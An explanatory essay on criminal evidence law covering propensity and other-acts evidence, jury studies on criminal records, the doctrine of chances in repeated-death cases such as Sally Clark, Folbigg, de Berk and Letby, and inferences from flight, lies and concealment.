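The first step supports the third only through the second. The argument from knowledge is sounder, because someone who has sold cocaine knows what it looks like, whatever his character. But few defendants claim they didn't recognize the drug, so the earlier conviction usually proves something nobody disputes.

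An earlier act can sometimes show intent without relying on character. If the man still had the same customers and owed the same supplier money, the earlier sales would be evidence of a continuing business. If a husband had attacked his wife a month before she fell downstairs, the attack would be evidence of hostility toward her in particular, though a skeptic could call that a propensity with only one victim. The doctrine of chances is another attempt to avoid reasoning from character, based on how often innocent misfortunes would recur around one person. But the critics seem right about the routine drug case, where the prosecution has only the old conviction and a purpose named in the rule's list.

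As a partial remedy, the Seventh Circuit bars prosecutors from using other acts to prove intent when the crime itself usually makes intent obvious, as with handing over drugs, unless the defendant makes a real issue of it. Intent is always at issue in crimes such as possessing drugs with intent to distribute them, but the judge must still find that the other acts help show intent without relying on the defendant's propensity to commit crimes, and must weigh the risk of unfair prejudice.

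### England lets jurors consider propensity

English prosecutors can offer earlier misconduct as evidence of propensity, without labeling it as something else. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 abolished the common law rules on bad character and replaced them with seven "gateways" in section 101. One admits evidence relevant to an important issue between prosecution and defense, and under section 103 these issues include whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offenses of the kind charged.

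The Court of Appeal's *Hanson, R. v* (2005) set out three questions for judges: whether the defendant's convictions establish a propensity to commit the kind of offense charged, whether that propensity makes it more likely that the defendant committed this offense, and whether relying on the convictions would be unjust or unfair. Nicky Hanson was accused of taking about £600 from a bedroom above a Halifax pub. His convictions for burglary and for theft from homes were admissible, but the court thought that his convictions for handling stolen goods and aggravated vehicle taking did not, on their own, show a propensity to burgle or steal.

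One conviction for setting fires may show a propensity to commit arson because the behavior is unusual, but one for shoplifting will not ordinarily show a propensity to steal. Few innocent suspects have a conviction for arson, but many have a criminal record of some kind. *The Silence Penalty* (Bellin, 2018) reports that 76% of the defendants in one study of American felony trials had a record. A fact that most defendants share is unlikely to help much in distinguishing the guilty from the innocent. The same reasoning applies to motives.

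The case of Vincent Gilmore, another applicant in *Hanson*, depended on his state of mind. Police stopped him at about half past midnight carrying electrical goods from a nearby shed, and he said he had found them by some bins and thought they were rubbish. Under the English rules, jurors can consider a defendant's propensity to steal when deciding whether to believe such an explanation. But judges must warn them that propensity does not prove he committed this offense and is only one factor to consider with the rest of the evidence. If there is little or no other evidence, judges should probably exclude his earlier convictions.

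According to the LCCSA's *R v Edward Paul Highton* (2005), a case summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, evidence admitted through one gateway can be used for any purpose to which it is relevant. So if a defendant's convictions are admitted because he attacked someone else's character, jurors may also use them as evidence of propensity. English law allows this reasoning more openly than Rule 404(b) does, and the warning addresses the inference that jurors are likely to draw. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on jurors giving a record no more weight than it deserves.

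### What a criminal record does to verdicts

Most experiments on criminal records concern their use as evidence of a defendant's credibility rather than his intent. In the United States, a defendant who testifies may have to answer questions about earlier convictions because they supposedly suggest a willingness to lie. The judge tells jurors to use the convictions only for that purpose. If jurors obeyed, a conviction for fraud would hurt a defendant more than one for robbery.

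Bellin gave 400 people recruited online one of four versions of a trial for stealing jewelry from a store. Those who heard of an earlier conviction also received the usual instruction. The defendant's testimony added no new facts.

| What the mock jurors heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| He testified and had a robbery conviction | 82% |
| He did not testify | 76% |
| He testified and had a fraud conviction | 73% |
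| He testified, and they heard of no conviction | 62% |

The robbery conviction, which resembled the crime charged, hurt the defendant more than the fraud conviction did. With about 100 people in each group, a gap of nine points could easily be chance, but earlier studies found a difference in the same direction. In an experiment by Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks, which Bellin describes, 70% of mock jurors convicted a man of murder if he had an earlier murder conviction, and 50% if he had one for perjury. Each group had only 20 people. Edith Greene and Mary Dodge found that hearing about a record at all had a larger effect, raising convictions in a mock bank robbery trial from 17% to 40%.

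Real trials are harder to interpret. In felony cases in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Washington and the Bronx in 2000 and 2001, juries convicted 76% of defendants with a record and 56% of those without one. But among defendants with a record, it made little difference whether the jury knew about it. Juries convicted 78% of those who testified and had their record revealed, and 71% of those who stayed silent and kept it hidden. Laudan and Allen concluded in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths* (2011) that admitting a record adds few convictions, and suggested that jurors can usually guess who has one.

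Bellin argues instead that jurors punish silence about as severely as they punish a record. Among defendants with no record, juries convicted 41% of those who testified and 70% of those who did not. They convicted silent defendants with records at almost the same rate, 72%, which is hard to explain if jurors can detect a hidden record. But only about 30 defendants were both silent and free of a record, and defendants choose whether to testify, perhaps for reasons that also affect the verdict. Bellin's explanation still fits better with the experiments, in which participants were randomly assigned what they heard. According to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*, Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans analyzed the same trials and found that knowing of a record significantly raised the chance of conviction when the other evidence was neither very strong nor very weak.

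Everyone in Bellin's experiment who heard of a conviction also received the limiting instruction, so the results cannot show whether the instruction reduced the conviction's effect, though they suggest it did not eliminate it. The instruction is probably harder to follow when the issue is intent, because jurors must use an old drug sale to decide what the defendant meant to do without concluding that he is a drug dealer. The Seventh Circuit recommends explaining to jurors, in plain language, why the law forbids that conclusion. But some defense lawyers prefer no instruction because it would remind jurors of the earlier misconduct.

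## When do repeated accidents show that they were not accidents?

Judges who exclude arguments from character may still let jurors hear that the same unusual misfortune has happened repeatedly around a defendant. The leading early case began in Sydney, where John and Sarah Makin took in the babies of unmarried mothers for a small payment. In 1892 Amber Murray gave them £3 and her infant son, Horace, whom they promised to raise as their own. Police later found the remains of fifteen infants buried in the yards of houses where the couple had lived.

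Prosecutors charged the Makins with murdering Horace. One buried baby would have been weak evidence of murder, because many infants died of illness at that time and a poor couple might have hidden a body to avoid paying for a funeral. But the jury also heard from other mothers who had handed over babies on similar promises, paid too little to support a child for long, and never seen their babies again.

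The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British colonies, approved this evidence in *John Makin and Sarah Makin his wife v The Attorney General*, which lawyers usually date to 1894. Prosecutors could not use other crimes to show that the Makins were the kind of people who would kill Horace, but they could use them to show whether his death was "designed or accidental". The judges published their reasons on December 12, 1893, four months after New South Wales hanged John Makin.

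A London jury heard a similar argument in 1915, at the "brides in the bath" trial of George Joseph Smith. Three women had drowned in their baths soon after going through a wedding ceremony with him: Bessie Mundy in 1912, Alice Burnham in 1913 and Margaret Lofty in 1914. Each time, Smith stood to gain from a will or a life insurance policy, and he had taken the woman to a doctor about a fit or headaches shortly before she died. Inquests had treated all three deaths as accidents. Prosecutors tried Smith only for Mundy's murder, but the judge let the jury hear about the other two deaths. The jury found him guilty, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

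American courts took up the argument after the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Woods* (1973). Paul Woods was a healthy five-month-old when he went to live with Martha Woods. Over the next few weeks, he repeatedly gasped for breath and turned blue, always when only she had access to him. He died at seven months. Doctors found no disease. A pathologist was 75% certain that someone had smothered Paul, and accepted that his remaining doubt was reasonable.

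The prosecution then showed that since 1945 nine other children in Woods's care had suffered at least twenty episodes of turning blue, and that several of them had died. The appeals court conceded that there was no legally sufficient proof that she had harmed any one of them. It upheld her conviction because it thought the chance that every episode was natural was remote when all the children were considered together. Judge Widener dissented, calling this a "bootstrap operation". The death certificates of the other children had named natural causes, and the pathologist conceded that one baby's symptoms were as consistent with malnutrition as with smothering.

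### The doctrine of chances

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called this argument the doctrine of chances, and illustrated it with two hunters. A hunter who hears a bullet from his companion's gun whistle past his head may accept that the companion stumbled. If it happens again, and a third bullet hits him, he will conclude that the companion was shooting at him. He can infer this without judging the companion's character, because three such accidents in a row are very unlikely.

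Edward Imwinkelried, in *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct*, gives two conditions for using the doctrine. The events must be similar enough to belong to one category, such as drownings in a bath, and the defendant must have been involved in them more often than a typical innocent person would be. A judge must therefore estimate how often such events happen to innocent people and compare that with how often they happened to the defendant.

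The argument can help to prove knowledge as well as intent. If police find drugs in a man's car and he denies knowing about them, his denial is less believable if they have found drugs in cars he was driving several other times. But the argument does not justify every use of an old conviction. In a 2021 case that Imwinkelried discusses, the Oregon Supreme Court imagined a man who says he took something by mistake and who has stolen twice before. Nobody thinks the earlier thefts were mistakes, so it makes no sense to ask how likely it is that all three were mistakes. Imwinkelried would still let prosecutors count an earlier event even if the defendant does not claim it was an accident, but he would not let jurors hear that it was deliberate.

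He defends the doctrine as a way around the ban on propensity reasoning in Rule 404(b), because jurors need only compare two explanations of the events. Critics reply that it still depends on the defendant's character. If murdering Burnham and Lofty made Smith no more likely to have murdered Mundy, their deaths are not evidence of how she died. They become evidence only if something connects the three deaths, such as Smith's willingness to kill wives for money. Bavli (2022), in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*, accepts that this is a kind of character evidence and proposes that judges admit it openly, after weighing its value against the risk of prejudice.

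The critics seem right that the inference relies on propensity. Even if a method of making money, rather than general wickedness, connected the deaths in Smith's case, a settled willingness to use that method is still a propensity. The better defense is that, in practice, jurors who ask how often brides drown are less likely to convict a man merely for being disreputable than jurors who hear about an old robbery.

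### Both explanations are improbable

A very small chance of coincidence does not by itself show that a crime took place, because repeated murder is also very rare. The two probabilities have to be compared:

$$\text{odds of crime}=\frac{P(\text{repeated crime})}{P(\text{repeated accident})}\times\text{likelihood ratio of the other evidence}$$

Suppose one newly married woman in 100,000 accidentally drowns in her bath (the numbers are invented). The chance that three particular women all drown this way is 1 in 1,000 trillion. Smith went through at least seven wedding ceremonies, which gives 35 ways of choosing three brides, so the chance that three of his brides would drown accidentally is about 1 in 29 trillion. Even if only one husband in 10 million murders three wives like this, murder is nearly three million times more probable than coincidence.

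That calculation multiplies the three probabilities, which is valid only if the deaths are independent. Independence is a fair assumption for unrelated women in different towns but a bad one for children of the same parents, who share genes and a home.

#### Sally Clark

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in 1996 and Harry in 1998. At her trial for murder in 1999, the pediatrician Sir Roy Meadow testified about cot death, the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. The chance of one in an affluent, non-smoking family like hers was 1 in 8,543, he said, so the chance of two was

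$$\frac{1}{8543}\times\frac{1}{8543}\approx\frac{1}{73{,}000{,}000}$$

He compared this to successfully backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a British horse race, four years in a row. The jury convicted her by ten votes to two.

The multiplication was wrong because it assumed the two deaths were independent. Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, estimated that a baby is between five and ten times more likely to die of cot death if a sibling already has. The starting figure was also too low. It allowed for the features of Clark's family that reduce the risk but not for both babies being boys, who die of cot death more often than girls.

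Jurors could also have mistaken 1 in 73 million for the chance that Clark was innocent, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. A lottery winner had perhaps one chance in 14 million of winning honestly, but that does not mean the winner almost certainly cheated. In 2001 the Royal Statistical Society publicly criticized both the figure and this interpretation of it.

Hill estimated from English data that single cot deaths outnumber single infant murders by about 17 to 1, double cot deaths outnumber double murders by about 9 to 1, and triple cot deaths outnumber triple murders by about 2 to 1. Repetition does make murder more likely, as the doctrine of chances predicts, but by much less than Meadow's multiplication implied. Meadow's rule of thumb was that one cot death is a tragedy, two are suspicious and three are murder unless proved otherwise, but on Hill's figures even three deaths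 are more likely to be natural.

With two deaths, the odds of murder start at 1 to 9. The rest of the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 90 to raise them to 10 to 1, Blackstone's threshold of about 91%. Hill's figures are rough, since some murders may be misclassified as cot deaths or vice versa. But the error would have to be very large for two deaths alone to prove murder.

The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to a possible infection in Harry. It added that the statistical evidence would probably have been a sufficient ground too. In 2004, in the case of Angela Cannings, who had lost three babies, the same court held that prosecutors should not ask a jury to infer murder from repeated unexplained deaths when reputable experts disagree about the cause and there is no other cogent evidence.

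### Four deaths in one family

Kathleen Folbigg's four children died in New South Wales between 1989 and 1999, aged from 19 days to 19 months. Pathologists found no physical evidence of smothering. The prosecution relied on the improbability of four natural deaths and on passages in her diaries, and in 2003 a jury convicted her of three murders and a manslaughter.

Years later, geneticists discovered that Folbigg and both her daughters carried a rare variant of CALM2, a gene that helps to control the heartbeat. A single shared cause like this can completely change the calculation. Imagine that in ordinary families one child in 1,000 dies suddenly, but that one family in 10,000 carries a mutation that kills half its children. Someone who ignored the mutation would put the chance of four sudden deaths in a family of four at one in a trillion. The true figure is at least

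$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4=\frac{1}{160{,}000}$$

which is about six million times higher. (These numbers are invented, and the real variant explained at most two of the deaths.)

A second public inquiry, led by the former judge Tom Bathurst, found a reasonable possibility that three of the children had died naturally, the daughters from heart conditions and one of the sons from a neurological disorder. The case that Folbigg had killed the fourth child, Caleb, then also failed, because it depended on the pattern of deaths. New South Wales pardoned her in June 2023, after twenty years in prison, and an appeal court quashed her convictions that December.

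Nobody had to prove that the variant killed anyone. Jurors at the original trial could reasonably have noticed that the chance of four natural deaths depended almost entirely on how many undiscovered diseases run in families, which they did not know. But in *Woods*, the ten children included adopted children and the children of friends, so no inherited disease could explain all the episodes. One adopted child also stopped having episodes once she left Woods's care. Those facts are stronger evidence against coincidence than the number of children.

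### Finding a cluster by looking for one

Hospitals raise a different problem, because thousands of nurses work near dying patients and some will be present at unusually many deaths by chance. If an innocent nurse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a suspicious run of deaths, then about ten out of 100,000 innocent nurses will have one. Finding such a run by searching all the hospital rosters is therefore weak evidence of guilt. It would be much stronger evidence if the nurse had been named before the deaths occurred, because the chance of such a run for that one nurse, if innocent, would be only 1 in 10,000.

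Lucia de Berk was a pediatric nurse in The Hague. After a baby died unexpectedly in 2001, her hospital searched its records for other suspicious incidents during her shifts. Dutch courts sentenced her to life imprisonment, ultimately for seven murders and three attempted murders. At her first trial, an expert said the chance of a nurse being present at so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million.

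That figure came partly from multiplying probabilities from three wards. For each ward, the expert had calculated the chance that an innocent nurse would be present for at least that many incidents. Multiplying these chances makes anyone who has worked on enough wards look guilty. For an average nurse, the chance is about one in two on each ward, so the product after ten wards is about 1 in 1,000.

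The data were also biased, because the people who helped decide which incidents were suspicious included some who already suspected de Berk. An ordinary death could count as suspicious because she had been there, and nobody searched as hard for incidents on other nurses' shifts. More children died on her main ward in the three years before she arrived than in the three years she worked there.

The statisticians Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong recalculated the odds with corrected data and allowed for some nurses ordinarily seeing more incidents than others, for example because of the shifts they work. They got figures between about 1 in 50 and 1 in 25. At those odds, hundreds of nurses in any large country would have seen as many incidents by chance.

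The appeal court that upheld de Berk's life sentence in 2004 said it was not relying on statistics. It found two of the killings proved by medical evidence and accepted weaker proof for the rest. This reasoning still used the doctrine of chances, though without numbers, and it made the other convictions depend on the first two. When further investigation undermined the finding that de Berk had poisoned a baby with digoxin, a heart drug, the other convictions lost their support. A Dutch court acquitted her of everything in 2010.

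The Royal Statistical Society drew on cases like this in *Healthcare Serial Killer or Coincidence?* (2022). It recommended that the people who classify deaths as suspicious not know who was on duty, and that investigators consult independent statisticians early. It also warned that ruling out chance does not prove murder. A nurse may see more deaths because she works more hours or looks after sicker patients, and deaths on a unit may rise because of infection or poor care.

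### Lucy Letby's case in December 2026

Lucy Letby, an English neonatal nurse, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. Juries convicted her in August 2023 and, on one more count, in July 2024. She maintains her innocence, and judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*.

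The prosecution showed jurors a chart of about two dozen suspicious events, on which Letby was the only nurse present every time, but did not give them a probability. Its medical experts testified that someone had harmed the babies, for instance by injecting air into their blood. The main expert has said that he identified suspicious cases from the medical notes without knowing who had been on duty. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England, points out that two juries convicted Letby on 15 counts in total, and that in May 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected arguments that the expert evidence was flawed (quoted in GB News' *Lucy Letby probe launched as CPS and police slammed*).

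Critics say the chart proves nothing because it left out deaths and collapses for which Letby was not charged. If a chart includes only the events that prosecutors blame on her, it will show her present at every one whether or not she is guilty. This is a good objection to the chart, but not to the medical evidence. In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists working unpaid for her defense reported that it had found no medical evidence of deliberate harm, and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care.

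Much depends on blood tests from two babies, which showed high insulin but little C-peptide, a substance the body releases along with its own insulin. The prosecution argued that someone must therefore have given the babies manufactured insulin, which would mean there was a poisoner on the unit regardless of the chart. Private Eye, a magazine that has campaigned on the case, cites an April 2026 paper by Geoff Chase and Helen Shannon, which found that premature babies can have such results without receiving insulin. Chase and Shannon have been helping with Letby's application, so their paper needs independent scrutiny, as does the evidence it disputes.

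The trial judge told jurors that once they were sure Letby had deliberately harmed one baby, they could consider how likely it was that others had collapsed naturally. This is a sensible use of the doctrine if the evidence about the first baby is sound, but a mistake there can lead to errors in other verdicts, as it did for de Berk.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) will next decide whether to send Letby's case back to the appeal courts, which it can do if there is a real possibility that they will overturn a conviction. According to the CCRC's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026), it received a preliminary application in February 2025 and was still receiving expert reports in January 2026. In July 2026 it directed London's Metropolitan Police to inquire into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal investigation on August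 21. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his testimony. In November her lawyers asked for an urgent review, saying that the defense had not received information about a prosecution expert (IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026)).

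As of early December 2026, the review and the police investigation continue, and all of Letby's convictions stand. The public inquiry that reported in September found that some of the babies could have been saved if the hospital had alerted the police. The inquiry started from the convictions, so its findings are not independent evidence that she was guilty. In January prosecutors declined to charge her over nine other children because the evidence did not meet their test, although the police had expected charges (The Independent's *No further criminal charges to be brought against killer nurse Lucy Letby* (2026)).

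### What repetition can prove

Smith's case remains a good model partly because of the order in which the police learned about the deaths. Alice Burnham's father read a newspaper report of Margaret Lofty's inquest, noticed the resemblance to his daughter's death and contacted the police. They learned of Bessie Mundy's death only after they had begun to suspect Smith. The first two drownings might have been a chance coincidence of the kind that somebody in England was bound to notice. But an innocent man who had lost two wives this way by chance would be very unlikely to have lost another, so Mundy's death tested the suspicion.

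The argument is sound when investigators define the events without knowing whether the suspect was present, and also count the events that happened in the suspect's absence. They must also have good reason to think that no innocent cause, such as a gene or a badly run ward, links the events. They must then compare how likely coincidence is with how likely repeated crime is, rather than treat a small chance of coincidence as proof. Few real cases meet all these conditions, so other evidence that at least one event was a crime matters a great deal.

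Even a sound argument shows only that the events were not all accidents. Imagine that ten patients die on a ward and that the evidence about each death, taken alone, makes murder 10% likely. If the deaths are independent, the probability that at least one was murder is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

This is ample reason to investigate, yet each death is still 90% likely to have been natural. Proof that one nurse committed a murder would raise the probability that the other deaths on her shifts were murders, but not to certainty, because a murderer's patients also die of natural causes.

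A jury that must decide whether a defendant killed a particular person therefore needs some evidence about that person's death. Letby's first jury acquitted her on two counts and could not agree on six others. In *Woods*, the appeals court concluded that "some or all of the other children" had died at Woods's hands, but it did not say which. It could be more definite about Paul because the pathologist's opinion already put the odds that someone had smothered him at 3 to 1. Raising those odds to 10 to 1 required a likelihood ratio of only about 3.3 from the pattern among the other children.

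## Do flight, concealment and lies show a guilty mind?

Prosecutors often use what a defendant did after the event as evidence of guilt, as they did with the bodies buried in the Makins' yards. They argue that a defendant who ran away, destroyed evidence or lied to the police must have believed he was guilty, and that he was in the best position to know. Lawyers call this belief "consciousness of guilt".

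In *United States v. Myers* (1977), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, divided the argument from flight into four inferences. The case began in Florida, whose federal appeals now go to the Eleventh Circuit. That court still quotes the four inferences and wants each one "sturdily supported" before a judge instructs jurors about flight. If a man dies outside a bar and a witness sees a customer hurrying away, an innocent explanation could defeat any of the four.

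| Inference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| From his behavior to flight | He was running for the last bus |
| From flight to consciousness of guilt | He was afraid of whoever had attacked the man |
| From consciousness of guilt to guilt about this crime | He had cocaine in his pocket |
| From guilt about this crime to actual guilt | He had shoved the man earlier and wrongly believed that the shove had killed him |

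If each inference is 80% likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.8^4\approx 0.41$$

That is the probability that he ran for the reason the prosecution gives and correctly believed he was guilty. It differs from the probability that he is guilty, because a killer might also have run for another reason, such as to catch a bus.

The Fifth Circuit held that a trial judge should not have told jurors that flight could show Larry Myers was guilty of robbing a Florida bank. About three weeks after that robbery, FBI agents followed Myers's girlfriend to a shopping mall, where he met her and left in a hurry. Three weeks later he robbed a bank in Pennsylvania, according to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Myers*, and agents eventually stopped him on a motorcycle in California. Witnesses disagreed about whether he had tried to get away,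 and even if he had, he could have been fleeing because of the Pennsylvania robbery.

The third inference also failed in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (1978). When federal agents knocked on Jackson's front door one February morning, he ran out of the back wearing only his pants. He said he was going to walk his dog. The judges didn't believe him, but they reversed his conviction for distributing heroin. The sale had taken place three and a half months earlier, and nothing suggested that he knew the agents had come about it. The prosecutor had mentioned the flight five times in her closing argument, at one point asking why Jackson would run "if he didn't do anything", but the jury had to decide only whether he had sold heroin on one particular day.

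Courts do not always examine the inferences so closely. In a later case, men ran from a car carrying both marijuana and migrants whom they appeared to be smuggling. The Fifth Circuit inferred that one of them, Dorantes, had fled because of the marijuana, although the migrants gave him another reason to run. In a burglary case, the same court relied on other evidence of guilt to conclude that a defendant had fled because he was guilty. Other evidence can properly help explain why someone ran, but jurors who then treat the flight as additional proof are counting some of that evidence twice.

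### Why innocent people run

The U.S. Supreme Court expressed doubts about flight as evidence of guilt as early as 1896, in *Hickory v. United States*. Deputy marshal Joseph Wilson had gone to arrest nineteen-year-old Sam Hickory for taking whiskey into Indian Territory. Hickory killed him and said Wilson had fired first. He admitted that he then panicked, hauled the body to a gulch a mile and a half away and hid Wilson's saddle and pistol. The trial judge read jurors the story of Cain and Abel and told them it was self-evident that "the wicked flee when no man pursueth".

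The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because this amounted to telling jurors that flight proved guilt. It noted that English law had once made a similar mistake by confiscating the goods of people who fled a felony charge, even if a jury acquitted them. Hickory's concealment also did little to settle the main dispute at his trial, because a teenager who had shot a lawman in self-defense might well have expected nobody to believe him.

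Three months later, in *Alberty v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed another murder conviction in which the jury had received a similar instruction. Alberty had shot a man he said he had found at his estranged wife's window, then moved to St. Louis and taken his father's name. He said he left because "my heart was broke". The justices listed other reasons why innocent people avoid the courts: fear of being taken for the culprit, reluctance to testify, the humiliation of arrest and the expense of a defense. They still let jurors consider flight, but not as sufficient proof of guilt.

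Some people have more reason than others to avoid the police. In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), Boston officers investigating a burglary were looking for three Black men, one in a red hoodie, one in a black hoodie and one in dark clothing. An officer called out to Jimmy Warren and a companion, who jogged away into a park. When another officer approached, Warren ran. Massachusetts's highest court held that the police lacked reasonable suspicion to stop him. It cited findings that Boston police stopped Black residents disproportionately often, and reasoned that a Black man might walk away to avoid the indignity of racial profiling as easily as to hide a crime. Under the ruling, judges may still count flight toward suspicion, but they should consider this explanation when deciding how much weight to give it.

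A likelihood ratio shows how much the explanation matters. Suppose that 40 of every 100 guilty suspects run from an approaching officer and 10 of every 100 innocent ones do (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 4, which raises odds of guilt of 1 to 4 to even odds, or 50%. If frequent stops mean that 30 of every 100 innocent people in a neighborhood run, the ratio falls to 1.33:

$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{40}{30}=\frac{1}{3}$$

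The probability of guilt is then only 25%, up from 20%. A juror who has never been stopped may assume the first figure for innocent people when the second is closer to the truth. There is little good data on the real figures. Records of police stops can show who had reason to avoid officers, but not how many of the people who ran were innocent.

### Lies and false alibis

In England, the standard warning about lies comes from *R v Lucas* (1981), a drugs case in which the prosecution relied on an accomplice. The Court of Appeal set four conditions that a lie told out of court must meet before it can support such a witness:

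1. The lie must be deliberate.
2. It must concern a material issue in the case.
3. The defendant must have told it because he realized he was guilty and feared the truth.
4. Something other than the accomplice's own testimony must show that it was a lie.

Lord Lane, the chief justice, added that people sometimes lie to bolster a just cause, out of shame, or to hide disgraceful behavior from their families. A married man may give a false alibi for the night of a murder because he was with a lover. In *Hickory*, the Supreme Court recalled an older case in which a man accused of murdering his missing niece brought another girl to court and claimed she was the niece. The court discovered the trick and convicted him, but the niece later turned up alive.

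English judges now give a version of this direction in cases without accomplices. Jurors may use a lie against the defendant only if they are sure that he told it and had no innocent reason for it, and they may not convict on the lie alone. The difficulty is that jurors have to decide that guilt explains the lie before they can use it as evidence of guilt. This is easier when the lie reveals knowledge of the crime. If a suspect denies owning a red-handled knife before the police have told anyone what the weapon was, shame or panic would not explain how he knew to mention that knife.

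A false alibi may also be an honest mistake, which would fail the first *Lucas* condition. In *Why Errors in Alibis Are Not Necessarily Evidence of Guilt*, Strange, Dysart and Loftus (2014) asked people with nothing to hide to account for the same past period on two occasions, and their accounts were often inconsistent. A wrong answer about an ordinary Tuesday three weeks ago is therefore weak evidence of lying, though it is stronger if the suspect asked a friend to confirm the story.

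### Hiding a body after murder or manslaughter

Even when concealment shows that a defendant knew he had committed a crime, it may not show which crime. Suppose that a man kills his partner and hides her body. To use invented numbers again, 20 of every 100 men who murder a partner hide the body, 20 of every 100 who commit manslaughter do, and so does 1 of every 100 whose partner dies by accident. The likelihood ratio for crime against accident is 20. For murder against manslaughter it is

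$$\frac{P(\text{hides the body if murder})}{P(\text{hides the body if manslaughter})}=\frac{0.20}{0.20}=1$$

Jurors who thought the two crimes equally likely before they heard about the body should still think so afterwards, no matter how sure they have become that he killed her unlawfully.

The Supreme Court of Canada stated in *R v White* (1998) that conduct cannot help jurors choose between two offenses if both explain it equally well. Four years earlier, the court had applied this rule to a man who admitted punching someone in a brawl but denied stabbing him. The man had run away, but he might have done so whether he had only punched the victim or had also stabbed him.

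A different defendant called White tested the limits of the rule in 2011. He admitted shooting a man in a Vancouver street but said the gun had gone off in a struggle. The prosecution pointed out that he ran without hesitating. A majority of the Court thought this could help to show intent, because someone whose gun had fired by accident might be expected to pause in shock. The dissenters thought the inference was dangerous, since people react to shock in very different ways. They seem right to worry, because jurors who don't know how often people run at once after an accidental shooting can only guess from what they think they would do themselves.

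Supreme Court of Canada judges disagreed more sharply in *R. v. Calnen* (2019). Paul Calnen told the police that his partner, Ms. Jordan, was leaving him, and that she swung at him during an argument, fell down the stairs and died. He said he panicked. He hid her body in the woods, moved it, burned it in two places and put the remains in a lake. Text messages suggested that he might have been abusive and that she had planned to take some of his property. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder, but an appeal court set the verdict aside.

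Everyone agreed that the jury could use the burning of Jordan's body as evidence that Calnen had killed her unlawfully. Four of the five Supreme Court judges thought it could also be evidence that he intended to kill her. Justice Sheilah Martin reasoned that the body would have revealed Jordan's injuries and how much force had caused them (Supreme Court of Canada, *Canada Supreme Court Reports*, 2019). Jurors could infer that Calnen destroyed it to hide how serious the crime was, because doing so was out of proportion to an accident or even to manslaughter.

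Justice Andromache Karakatsanis replied that people who kill without meaning to may also go to great lengths to avoid being caught. Nobody knew what injuries the body would have shown, so she thought inferring an intent to kill from its destruction was speculation. Evidence of a bad relationship did not help prove intent either, since it made both murder and manslaughter more likely.

Martin's argument works only if murderers burn bodies more often than people who commit manslaughter do. They may, because a body with many stab wounds is more incriminating than one with a single bruise. But a man who struck only one blow also destroys the evidence of that by burning the body, and someone who hopes nobody will ever learn of a death may not be thinking about degrees of homicide. If 30% of murderers and 20% of people guilty of manslaughter burned the body, the burning would shift even odds of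 murder to 3 to 2, or a 60% probability. The evidence would then be relevant, which is all it needs to be admitted, but it would fall far short of proof. Martin herself thought the prosecution's case for murder was borderline.

She would have ordered a new trial for another reason. The trial judge had not warned jurors against reasoning that a man who could burn his partner's body was the kind of man who would murder her. The other three judges in the majority on intent thought the instructions were adequate. Calnen's lawyer had not asked for such a warning and had used Calnen's bad behavior to make his confession to that behavior seem candid. The Court restored the murder conviction.

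### Wiped phones

Deleting data can destroy evidence, but it is often innocent. People clear old messages to save space or to keep conversations unrelated to any crime private, and some apps delete messages automatically. Automatic deletion of every message after a week therefore shows little about the phone owner's state of mind, but deleting one conversation out of hundreds an hour after a call from the police is stronger evidence of a guilty mind.

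In Australia in July 2023, Erin Patterson served beef Wellington containing death cap mushrooms to four relatives of her estranged husband, and three of them died. She took a food dehydrator to a dump and told the police that she had never owned one. She also factory-reset a phone while officers were searching her house, and reset it again remotely the next day, when they had the phone. At her trial in 2025, she admitted lying but said the deaths were an accident and that she had panicked because she feared people would blame her. The jury convicted her of three murders and an attempted murder.

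Both a poisoner and a careless cook might wipe photographs of mushrooms from a phone and throw away a dehydrator once they knew what had made the guests ill. That conduct is good evidence that Patterson connected her own mushrooms with the deaths, but weaker evidence that she meant to kill. The prosecution's better argument was that she didn't tell doctors about wild mushrooms while they were treating her guests. A cook who had poisoned people by accident, and suspected how, would have had a strong reason to speak even if she was frightened. But this argument depends on when she began to suspect, which was in dispute. The jury also had other evidence, so we can't tell from the verdict how much weight it gave to the phone.

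In the state of Victoria, where the trial took place, jurors may treat such conduct as a sign that the defendant believed she had committed the crime only if it has no other reasonable explanation. Even then, they must decide from all the evidence whether she really was guilty. These two steps correspond to the third and fourth *Myers* inferences.

### Should judges mention flight at all?

American practice on instructing jurors about flight varies. California law requires judges to give an instruction when the prosecution relies on flight. Under the standard wording, flight may show awareness of guilt but cannot prove guilt by itself. In *United States v. Antoine*, a federal judge added that the guilt had to concern the crime charged, "not some other crime".

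Florida's highest court has discouraged the jury instruction on flight since *Fenelon v. State* (1992), because it saw no good reason for judges to comment on flight when they do not comment on other evidence. In *Crocker v. State*, Florida's First District Court of Appeal cited an earlier ruling against giving the instruction where jurors would have to base one inference on another and other reasons for the defendant's conduct were equally plausible.

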